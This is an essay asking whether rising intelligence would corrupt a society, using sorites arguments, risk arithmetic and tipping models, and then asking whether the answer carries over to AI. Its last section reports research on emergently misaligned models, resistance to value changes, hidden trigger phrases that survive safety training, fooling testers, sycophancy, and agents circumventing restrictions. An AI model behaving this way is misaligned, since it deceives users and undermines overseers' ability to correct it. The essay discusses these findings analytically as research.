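The skeptic's argument has the same form as a puzzle about heaps. One grain of wheat isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so it seems that a million grains aren't a heap either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* traces the puzzle to the fourth-century BC Greek philosopher Eubulides, and its name to *soros*, the Greek word for heap.

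Words such as "heap", "bald" and "old" have blurred boundaries and seem to tolerate small differences. A thin man who gains an ounce is surely still thin. Graff (1997) points out in *The Phenomena of Vagueness* that, by this principle, a man who weighs 100 pounds would still be thin after gaining 400 more, one ounce at a time. Most philosophers agree that we should reject the principle, but Graff adds that rejecting it doesn't by itself solve the paradox.

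The argument also works backward. If a million grains make a heap, and removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, then a single grain is a heap. Someone who assumed that a society with an average IQ of 190 would be evil could likewise subtract three points at a time and "prove" that ours is already evil.

Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning fails. Epistemicists think vague words have exact boundaries, so if the society became evil, one particular year would be the first evil one, but we could never find out which. Supervaluationists think a vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways. If the society became evil, there would be a first evil year under each definition, but not the same year under all of them. Supervaluationists would therefore say it is true that there is a first evil year, but not true of any particular year that it is the first. On either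 view, a society could turn evil even if nobody could say when, just as a man can go bald without anyone knowing which hair made the difference.

The comparison with a heap doesn't help the pessimist much, because everyone agrees that a million grains make a heap, but people dispute whether the society of year 30 would be evil. The skeptic's conclusion may be true, but it needs a better argument.

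Average IQ also doesn't determine whether a society is evil, whereas the number of grains of wheat more or less determines whether they form a heap. The amount of cruelty in a society comes closer to determining whether it is evil. Even if a *slight* increase in cruelty never makes a decent society evil, three more IQ points might cause a large increase in cruelty.

### Adding up the yearly chances

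A pessimist who can't name the year may still say the society is bound to turn evil eventually. People have long argued this way about nuclear war. According to The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow declared in 1960 that nuclear war within a decade was "a mathematical certainty".

If the society had a 1% chance each year of turning evil permanently, the chance that it had turned would be about 39% after 50 years (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and would approach 100% over time.

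Now suppose the yearly chance starts at 1% but shrinks by a tenth each year, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. As the years go on, the sum of these chances approaches 10% but never reaches it. The chance that something ever happens can't be greater than the sum of its yearly chances, so the society has a better than 90% chance of never turning.

More generally, let *p*ₜ be the chance that the society turns in year *t* if it hasn't turned before. The chance that it never turns is

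(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

As long as no single year makes the turn certain, this product is zero if and only if the yearly chances sum to infinity. The turn is therefore inevitable only in that case.

| Yearly chance of an irreversible turn | Turned by year 50 | Turned by year 100 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 39% | 63% | certain |
| 1%, shrinking by a tenth each year | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
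| 1%, shrinking by 10%, then 9%, then 8.1%… | 20% | 33% | certain |
| 1%, then ½%, then ⅓%, then ¼%… | 4.4% | 5.1% | certain |

*The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) shows that war never becomes certain if its yearly chance keeps falling by the same proportion, but does if that proportion steadily shrinks. The third row illustrates the second case. The yearly chance that the society turns evil levels off at about 0.36%, so it eventually does.

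In the last row, society is also certain to turn eventually, but the chance that it has done so would take about 10³⁰ years to pass 50%. So even if corruption is mathematically inevitable, we can infer almost nothing from that about the next few centuries.

In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, Rendall (2022) thinks that the yearly risk of nuclear war is probably closer to one in a hundred than one in a million, and that war is therefore only a matter of time. He thinks this is true even though people partly control the risk, just as a city with ten murders a year can expect another within the decade even though people partly control murder.

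The Strategist's article objects that years aren't like coin flips, because people respond to what has happened. Nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had made it likely in 1962. The formula allows for this, since each year's chance can depend on earlier events. The article also cites a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the risk is 1% this year and each year's risk is 80% of the previous year's, the total risk for all time is only 5%.

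Rendall and The Strategist don't really disagree about the mathematics. Rendall says that war is coming "barring major change", and a risk that shrank by a fifth every year forever would be a major change. Nobody has shown that governments can reduce it that fast. But pessimists about intelligence have an equal burden to show that people who get smarter every year would never reduce the danger fast enough.

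The danger could also grow, as in the worked example about engineered plagues, where the number of people able to release one rose each year. According to *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), a civilization with a 50% chance of lasting 600 years would have the same chance of lasting only about 190 years if the number of actors able to destroy it grew by 1% a year.

Stopping the rise in IQ wouldn't necessarily make the society safe. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) study technology rather than intelligence, and point out that a civilization that stops developing while some yearly risk remains will eventually meet disaster. A civilization can last only if it keeps getting safer. They think this might happen because richer people have more to lose and can more easily afford precautions, so the yearly risk could rise for a while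 and then fall.

### Turning back

All of this assumes that the society can never recover. Suppose instead that a decent society has a 1% chance of turning evil each year, and an evil one has a 9% chance of becoming decent again. Such a society is certain to turn evil at some point, but in the long run it spends only a tenth of its time evil. If *x* is that share, turns and recoveries balance when 0.01(1 − *x*) = 0.09*x*, which gives *x* = 0.1. Its decent periods last 100 years on average and its evil ones about eleven.

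The chance of recovery therefore matters as much as the chance of turning. If cleverer secret police reduced the chance of recovery from 9% to 1%, the society would be evil half the time, and at 0.1% it would be evil 91% of the time. Cleverer dissidents might instead raise the chance of recovery. Recovery would be impossible if a plague had killed everyone. It might also be harder for a society with no outside enemies, since West Germany became a stable democracy only after foreign armies had defeated the Nazis.

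### How a small change could tip a society

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Granovetter (1978), shows how a small cause can have a large effect. It defines a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group that would have to join first. A few people riot even if nobody else does, while respectable citizens hold back until nearly everyone has joined.

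In a hypothetical office of 100 customs officers, one takes bribes whatever the others do. Another will start once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on up to the last, who needs to see all 99 others do it. The first officer's bribes bring in the second, whose bribes bring in the third, until the whole office is corrupt. In an otherwise identical office, the second officer is slightly more scrupulous and needs to see two colleagues take bribes, so nobody follows the first. The average threshold is 49.5 colleagues in the corrupt office and 49.51 in the other, so a survey of the average officer's honesty would be useless for predicting which office becomes corrupt.

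Small differences between real offices probably matter less than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that such differences affect the outcome less when individuals behave a little randomly. An officer who occasionally took a bribe on impulse might be enough to bridge the gap in the second office.

Tipping points can also occur without such gaps. In models like Granovetter's, as *Modelling social norms* explains, the share of people doing something at the next step equals the share whose thresholds are below the present level. Suppose people's thresholds for cheating on their taxes form a bell curve with an average of 25% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each year's gain in intelligence makes cheating slightly easier to hide, which lowers the average threshold by one point. If people keep reacting to each other until nothing changes, this happens:

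| Year | Average threshold | Share who end up cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 24% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 23% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 22% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 21% | nearly everyone |

The threshold falls by the same amount in the fourth year as in each of the first three. But once the average threshold drops below about 21.5%, cheating can no longer settle at a low level. Each group of new cheats brings in another, and after about a dozen rounds almost everybody is cheating. Before that, the cheating rate rises only from 0.8% to 2.6%, which would give officials little warning.

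The change is also hard to undo. With these numbers, the average threshold would have to rise to about 79% before honesty returned, because people surrounded by cheats have little reason to stop cheating. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter’s threshold model for social tipping* finds both the sudden jump and the difficulty of reversing it in a more detailed model.

A society could have a turning point, but when it came would depend on how willing people are to copy each other rather than on a particular IQ. *Tipping Points for Norm Change in Human Cultures* (De, Nau and colleagues, 2018) links the speed of norm change to how strongly people conform, which varies between cultures. In the simulations in *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking*, a new practice spread quickly when more than 25% of the population was committed to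 it and not at all when less than 19% was. Nobody has measured the corresponding threshold for serious wrongdoing.

The same mechanism can also make people better. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* cites smoking in public places and same-sex marriage as cases of widespread norm change. If rising intelligence made tax cheats easier to catch, thresholds for cheating would rise, and a corrupt society might suddenly become honest.

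It isn't clear whether more thinking would make people more or less cooperative. Bear and Rand (2016), in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation*, modeled people who can either follow an impulse or stop to think before they play a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, evolution sometimes favored people who cooperated by instinct and used thought to find the occasions when cheating was safe. It never favored people who used thought to overcome an impulse to cheat. *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) shows that this result, which looks bad for a society in which everyone gets better at thinking, depends on an assumption about how the effort of stopping to think varies. Under other assumptions, evolution can also favor people whose first impulse is to cheat but who cooperate once they have thought about the future. These people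 resemble the more intelligent players in Proto and colleagues' experiments, who learned to cooperate when the game was likely to continue.

### Whether the pace matters

*Rate-Induced Transitions in Networked Complex Adaptive Systems* (2023) argues that societies and ecosystems can fail when conditions change faster than they can adjust. Altitude can affect people in a similar way. A climber who takes two weeks to reach 5,000 meters may feel fine there, while someone who arrives by helicopter can become dangerously ill because their body hasn't had time to adapt.

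Upbringing would lag furthest behind the rise in IQ. A thirty-year-old in year 30 would have learned most of his ideas of right and wrong by about year 10, when the average IQ was 130. By year 30 it would be 190. At the pace of the Flynn effect, the average would have risen by only six points over the same twenty years. *Parallels and promising directions* (2018) discusses the hypothesis that ethical norms are "sticky" because people get them mainly from their parents. People also punish others for breaking these norms and feel guilty when they do so themselves.

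The persistence of moral norms learned in childhood could protect the society or harm it. An accountant whose parents taught her that lying is shameful may leave a new loophole alone, even if she could easily use it. But her parents couldn't have warned her about temptations that nobody had thought of when she was a child.

If the norms people grew up with lag twenty years behind their ability, the gap between the two reaches 60 points by year 20 and stays there. If this gap corrupts people, the trouble should start within the first generation. A society that got through its first twenty or thirty years would have less to fear from the pace of the rise afterward, unless the damage built up.

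But a slower rise isn't always safer. Suppose the risk of disaster depends only on the average IQ, and is 1% a year while that average is between 130 and 160. A society gaining three points a year would spend ten years in that range and face a total risk of about 10%, while one rising at the pace of the Flynn effect would spend a century there and face a total risk of 63%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make this argument about technology and conclude that moving faster through dangerous stages usually lowers the total risk.

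They also describe a case where faster development increases the risk instead. If safeguards improve on a schedule that people can't speed up, dangers can arrive before the safeguards are ready. In one of their examples, this takes the total risk from finite to infinite, so a catastrophe that people might have avoided becomes certain. A later version of their paper, which 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, adds that faster growth increases the danger from experiments if doing more of them at once makes each one riskier.

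In the imagined society, air filters might improve in proportion to the intelligence of the engineers who design them, but children would still take eighteen years to grow up.

### If only some people gain

Suppose that only a tenth of the population becomes more intelligent, a possibility that Hunt raised. For the society's average to rise by three points a year, each of them would have to gain 30 points a year. After two years they would average 160 and everyone else 100, but the overall average would be only 106. About one in 31,600 of the others would be as intelligent as the favored group's average member, so hardly anyone outside the group could audit its accounts or follow its lawyers' arguments.

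An unequal rise could be dangerous even if the people who gained most became no worse morally. Within a couple of years it could give swindlers an enormous advantage over their victims, whereas a uniform rise would give them no new advantage. A society could then go bad at an average IQ of 106, even though it would have been decent at 160 had everyone gained equally.

*Globalization and the rise and fall of cognitive control* (Mosleh, Kyker and colleagues, 2020) models a population in which some people deliberate more and others act more on habit. The deliberate thinkers may exploit the others, for example by selling them drugs or deceiving them. The others may also harm the deliberate thinkers, for example by overusing antibiotics that careful researchers developed. The model fits this case imperfectly, because people can copy habits of thought from each other but not an extra 60 IQ points.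 It still suggests that the people left behind would be a danger to the favored group as well as its possible victims, since they could misuse its inventions.

### Who decides that it has turned

By year 40, the society might have closed every prison and slaughterhouse and abolished the family, so that trained professionals raise all children. A visitor from today might admire the closures but find the abolition of the family monstrous. The residents would be just as appalled that today any two adults may raise a child without training.

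Values might drift with no tendency to get better or worse. People living a century before us and a century after us would then, on average, be about equally far from our values. We would call the changes leading up to us progress because they made people more like us, and call later changes corruption because they made people less like us. Every other generation could see itself as the high point for the same reason.

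Anyone who sincerely thinks torture is wrong also thinks that a society which comes to accept it has become worse, whether by accident or by argument. So a reader commenting on *for the past in some ways we are moral degenerates* seems too quick to argue that values which drift at random become different, not worse. Random drift does, however, undermine our confidence that our own values are the right ones to judge by, since we would have got them by accident too.

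Musschenga and Meynen (2021) hold that a change is progress only if the later state is better overall and grew out of the earlier one in the right way. An architect who alters a plan at random and happens to improve it hasn't made progress in designing the house. For the society, we should therefore ask how its people came to give up the family as well as whether they were right to. They may have found that many children suffered at home, tried alternatives and compared the results. Or a government that wanted obedient citizens may have taken the children away, and people later got used to it.

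Karnofsky, in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, addresses the objection that we needn't care what future people think of us, since they will merely have different opinions. He had proposed trying to make decisions that would look good after a great deal of moral progress, not just to whoever is alive later. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, but they owned slaves. If we think they should have listened to later critics of slavery, we should allow that people in year 40 might have something to teach us. But we might not be able to follow their reasons, and so couldn't tell a real moral discovery from a persuasive excuse.

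Philosophers haven't settled whether history tends toward moral progress or decline. Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, thinks the case for decline is weak. He explains moral progress through cultural evolution, in which institutions preserve improvements and pass them on, and denies that moral realism can explain it. A realist would say that in a dispute about the family, at most one side can be right, whether or not either can prove it. Masny, in *The Shape of History*, distinguishes whether the world is improving from whether improvement matters in itself. Suppose two histories contain equally good lives overall, but one goes from bad to good and the other from good to bad. Someone who prefers the first history has a reason to regret a late turn to evil in addition to the harm it does.

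How much it matters who judges depends on what "evil" means. If it means a catastrophe, such as a plague that kills everyone, there is no later generation to disagree with us. Bad conduct is also fairly easy to recognize, because people in most periods have objected to being robbed or murdered, even when they approved of doing it to others. Judgments about a society's aims are the most likely to change over time, and today's standards for them are the hardest to defend as final.

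People who fear such drift might try to fix their descendants' values in advance. Rini (2015) lists Thomas Douglas, along with Persson and Savulescu, as arguing for using technology to direct the morality of future generations, and Bernard Williams and Jürgen Habermas as arguing against it. She adds that thinking about the moral future makes questions about whether moral facts exist no longer seem remote from ordinary life. Fixing people's values might prevent a change we would hate, but it would also make our own mistakes permanent. A European government with that power in 1750 might well have used it to prevent anyone from ever objecting to slavery.

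## Whether the answer for people carries over to AI

No government has ever managed to determine the values of later generations, but companies that build AI systems try to give each new system its values before the public uses it. Someone who thinks that a smarter humanity need not turn evil might also think that more intelligence shouldn't make these systems evil. Very clever people are about as decent as anyone else, and nobody has found a level of intelligence at which people become cruel.

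The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has an imaginary optimist make a similar argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. The optimist says that almost none of the minds anyone has met, human or artificial, are ruthless sociopaths, so it would be strange to expect one.

Intelligence alone is no reason to expect malice. If it produced malice in every mind, psychologists should have found more malice in clever people, but on average they found almost no difference.

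Most people who fear AI don't think intelligence creates evil. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if companies build it with current methods. Yet in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website, they recommend raising human intelligence. They hope that people a step or two smarter than Einstein would notice when they were rationalizing and could work out how to build AI safely. They would hardly recommend this if they thought intelligence corrupts people. They fear AI because they think developers can't control which aims a system acquires in training.

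Byrnes explains how harmless instructions could produce harmful aims. Some training methods reward a system for reaching an objective by any means available. A system rewarded for making people happy might drug them, and one penalized for lying might learn to avoid getting caught. More intelligence would help it do either. Byrnes is worried about the aims a mind starts with, whereas the analogy is about what happens to those aims as the mind gets smarter.

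### Inherited drives

Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans come "pre-aligned", since even the smartest have the same basic social motives as everyone else. An AI system doesn't inherit these motives. Byrnes thinks that evolution kept people from being ruthless by giving them social instincts, and that nobody yet knows how to give a machine an equivalent. His *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* lists beliefs that come easily to people with these instincts, including that kindness is natural and that treating other people like a car engine is a weird anomaly.

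Heylighen draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same difference. Evolution also made people compete for food and rank, and AI systems have no such history. If the power fails, a language model (a program that learns to predict text) does nothing to restore it. Companies keep the systems that users find helpful, so Heylighen expects AI to flatter people rather than conquer them. He thinks flattery is dangerous too, and cites cases, some ending in suicide, in which chatbots encouraged people's delusions.

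Heylighen is probably right that a machine without inherited drives wouldn't want power for the reasons a Roman emperor did. But it could still seek power as a means to some other goal, and without those drives it might have no sympathy to hold it back.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks smarter humans would be a greater worry than AI. In *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), he points out that we already know people want power and status, that clever people plot coups, and that power tends to corrupt them. The history of Nazi Germany supports him. But he has a much more extreme program in mind than Yudkowsky and Soares do. He imagines genetically selected people with IQs in the 300s, and estimates that a trillion dollars could pay for ten million of them a year. Yudkowsky and Soares would start with visibly altruistic people, raise their intelligence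 slowly and modestly, and have them work in a well-designed institution. Even then, they think it reasonable to worry about a power grab.

### Upbringing

Deutsch thinks a true AGI would be a person, so he would reply that it would learn right and wrong by growing up in our culture. He told Walker that creating one without giving it the means to join our society would be a crime against the AGI and humanity. He thinks present societies already raise children remarkably well, because at most about one person in 100 million becomes a serious danger to civilization. He expects people to do even better with AGIs, whose makers would know they were doing something new. Pinker would rather build AI as a tool than as an agent that might become a rival.

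Deutsch's figure is a guess, and it describes children who are born ready to care what their parents think. A crocodile raised with the same devotion would not come to care. Deutsch could answer that an AGI, unlike a crocodile, could criticize its own ideas, but that would help only if criticism gave the AGI a reason to care about anyone else. He also told Walker in 2023 that he saw no sign of anyone achieving AGI, so his reply offers little reassurance about systems that can do great damage without being people in his sense.

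Training gives developers more control than parents have. Millidge notes that a child who recognizes propaganda may do the opposite of what it recommends, while a model that learns only by predicting its training text can't. He worries more about training by reward, in which a system might only pretend to comply. Developers also increasingly write the training material themselves. But choosing a model's training text doesn't guarantee control over what it learns, and Millidge's claim that we know "exactly" how AI systems work is true only at a high level, as he acknowledges.

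Heylighen offers a different reason for hope. Language models learn from human writing, and if you ask one to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is", it will almost certainly add something like "morally wrong", because people usually finish such sentences that way. He argues that a model therefore absorbs the writers' values along with their knowledge, so the orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from goals, doesn't apply to it. He adds that models' moral reasoning seems to improve along with their general reasoning.

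Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* with the example of an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a bar will say. Learning this doesn't make her drunk, and being drunk would make her predictions worse. They argue that a model can likewise learn to predict kind people without becoming kind.

The example shows that one can predict kind behavior without being kind. But an actress who played a devoted nurse on a real ward, and never left the role, would still look after her patients. A model's conduct therefore depends on whether its role would survive new situations and further training. Human writing is also full of swindlers and murderers, so a model that learned to play a nurse from it can play those roles too.

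Byrnes accepts that imitating people keeps today's language models from being ruthless, but he doesn't expect this to last. Humans invented science and industry with nobody to copy, and he argues that a machine able to do the same would have to search for whatever actions achieve its goals, which would bring the ruthlessness back. A reader replies that a system built on imitation might keep humanlike goals as it learned to do more. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes a middle position, agreeing that people will find it harder to predict how motives apply in new cases when those motives are strange, but finding some reassurance in how well present systems already behave.

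### Dependence and copying

People have to get along because they need each other. A gifted surgeon still needs other people to grow her food, police her street and keep her company. At present AI systems depend on people too, since a company can switch off its own computers. That could change if machines came to run the power stations and factories, and people might meanwhile come to depend on the machines. Millidge warns that any society that hands its intellectual and economic work to smarter beings will soon rely on their decisions.

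The thought experiment avoids this problem because everyone gains together. If only the machines improve, the situation is closer to the case where a tenth of the population gains and nobody else can audit its accounts.

AI systems also differ from people in that they can be copied. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a human upbringing produces someone dangerous, and the same chance that a training run produces a dangerous AI system. Among a million people raised separately, about 10,000 would be dangerous, and the other 990,000 could help to control them. A million copies of one AI system would most likely all be safe, but there would be a 1% chance that all of them were dangerous. The expected number of dangerous minds is the same in both cases, but if the copies were dangerous, there might be no well-meaning majority of equal ability to control them.

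Millidge counts copying as an advantage because developers have to get only one system right. Unlike with a person, they can also test copies under different conditions, return to an earlier version when they find a fault, and retrain it. The advantage depends on how good the tests are. Millidge concedes that a system that finally passes may have lost its bad aims or may have fooled its testers.

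### Speed

The blogger Scott Alexander once imagined computers gaining intelligence at a steady rate much like the one in the thought experiment. In his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), they gain two points a year on an invented scale that runs from animals to geniuses. He warns in capitals that IQ doesn't really work this way. Then he suggests that evolution implies a different scale, because it took about 50 million years to get from the first ratlike creatures to chimpanzees but only about 5 million to get from chimpanzees to humans. Einstein required no further evolution at all. The two scales give very different dates:

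| Computers match | First scale | Year | Second scale | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a chimpanzee | 30 | 2035 | 60 | 2035 |
| the "village idiot" | 60 | 2050 | 90 | 2050 |
| an average person | 100 | 2070 | 98 | 2054 |
| Einstein | 200 | 2120 | 100 | 2055 |

On the first scale, some people would still be smarter than the machines for fifty years, which would give people time to test the machines and build institutions. On the second, they would have one year. A legislature that took five years to pass a law might start work when computers matched the least intelligent people and finish when they matched Einstein.

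If people gained three points a year on the first scale, as in the thought experiment, computers gaining two would never catch up. In reality, computers are improving while people's scores have stalled in several countries. Alexander wrote in 2016 that no AI could pass a first-grade reading test. An editor later noted that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored better than 89% of people on the SAT and the bar exam. Exams are a narrow measure of intelligence, but after that result it is no longer reasonable to expect AI to take until 2050 to reach the level of the village idiot.

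Speed also helps the developers. Millidge points out that anyone trying to breed kinder geniuses would have to wait about twenty years to see the result of each experiment, while AI researchers can train many systems and compare them. Whether the pace makes AI more dangerous depends on whether researchers learn to correct systems' aims as quickly as they learn to make the systems more capable.

### How training can change a model's aims

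Experiments have shown that training can give a model aims that nobody intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and didn't mention it. When asked eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no malicious answers to the same questions.

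The flawed code alone wasn't enough to cause the change, because the effect all but disappeared when the users in the examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly harm its users, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere. This fits Heylighen's view that values and knowledge come together in human writing, but it counts against his optimism, because a small amount of training brought out the wrong values. It also supports the central point of people who fear AI, since the model's aims appeared to change without any increase in its intelligence.

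*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) examined the same effect in three sizes of a later model, GPT-4.1. Training on either trivia or code made the models harmful, and they then described themselves as more harmful. Corrective training brought the scores back down in nearly every case, but the smallest model trained on code ended up worse than before the correction. The larger models were more susceptible to the harmful training, as earlier studies had found. Perhaps more capable models generalize more readily from a few examples, whether those examples are good or bad.

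### Whether more capable models behave better

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving money or saving a life, and checked whether the choices were consistent. Inconsistent loops, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, became rarer as models became more capable, and fell below 1% in the largest. Some of the consistent preferences were ugly. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. The choices of more capable models also showed more opposition to having their values changed.

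The developers presumably did not mean to teach any of this. But a forced choice can create a preference that did not exist before, and someone who must choose between two strangers' lives on a questionnaire may never act on the answer. The study is better evidence that capable models answer consistently than that they have goals they would pursue.

Other research finds that some faults get worse as models get larger, while others improve. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews these results and cites a comparison of two image-reading models, one about ten times the size of the other. The larger model relied on shortcuts in the wording of questions much less often (4.7% vs. 27.5%), but it more often gave in to users who misdescribed the picture (95.3% vs. 72.4%).

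Canale also measured how much extra training it takes to correct a fault as models grow. The model for this is *B* = *aN*^*α*, where *N* is the size of the AI system, *B* is the computing power needed for the correction, and *a* is a constant. If *α* is below 1, the cost of correction grows more slowly than the system does. If it is above 1, the correction takes up an ever larger share of the developer's budget. In a family of models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), Canale found:

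| Fault | *α* | Cost of correcting a model ten times the size |
|---|---|---|
| Giving false answers | −0.05 | 0.9 times as much |
| Saying it would seek power or resist correction | 0.48 | 3 times as much |
| Agreeing with whatever the user thinks | 0.89 | 8 times as much |

All three estimates are below 1, but the third is uncertain enough that the true value could be above 1. For the first two, the effort required rose faster among the biggest models. Canale also planted a hidden fault that made a model answer with an insult whenever a secret phrase appeared. Trainers who knew the phrase removed the fault with at most 256 examples. When they didn't know it, ordinary safety training failed at four of the five model sizes tested. People worried about AI fear this kind of fault, which developers can't correct because they don't know what to look for. Canale makes no claim about how these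 results apply to the most advanced systems.

A trend among small models can reverse among larger ones. In *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026), among eight small models from one family, those better at reasoning were less truthful, with a correlation of −0.989. Among large models from other families, those better at reasoning were also more truthful. The truthfulness test covers popular misconceptions, so the small models may just have been learning what people wrongly believe. Still, a prediction about the large models based only on the first eight would have been wrong, and psychologists who extrapolate from people with IQs of 80 to 126 could make the same kind of mistake.

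*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) tested ten versions of recent models as agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, in scenarios that gave them a reason to misbehave. Their rates of misbehavior ranged from 22% to 98%, and eight of the ten exceeded 65%. Some highly capable models tended to get around restrictions indirectly, while a smaller one ignored them. Capability can't fully explain this difference, because DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, was also reckless. The scenarios were tests, so these rates don't measure how often the models misbehave in ordinary use.

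An AI system can get around restrictions without ill will, for instance because it helps the system finish a task. So although the analogy with people is a reason not to expect hatred from such a system, it doesn't suggest that the system will stop when told.
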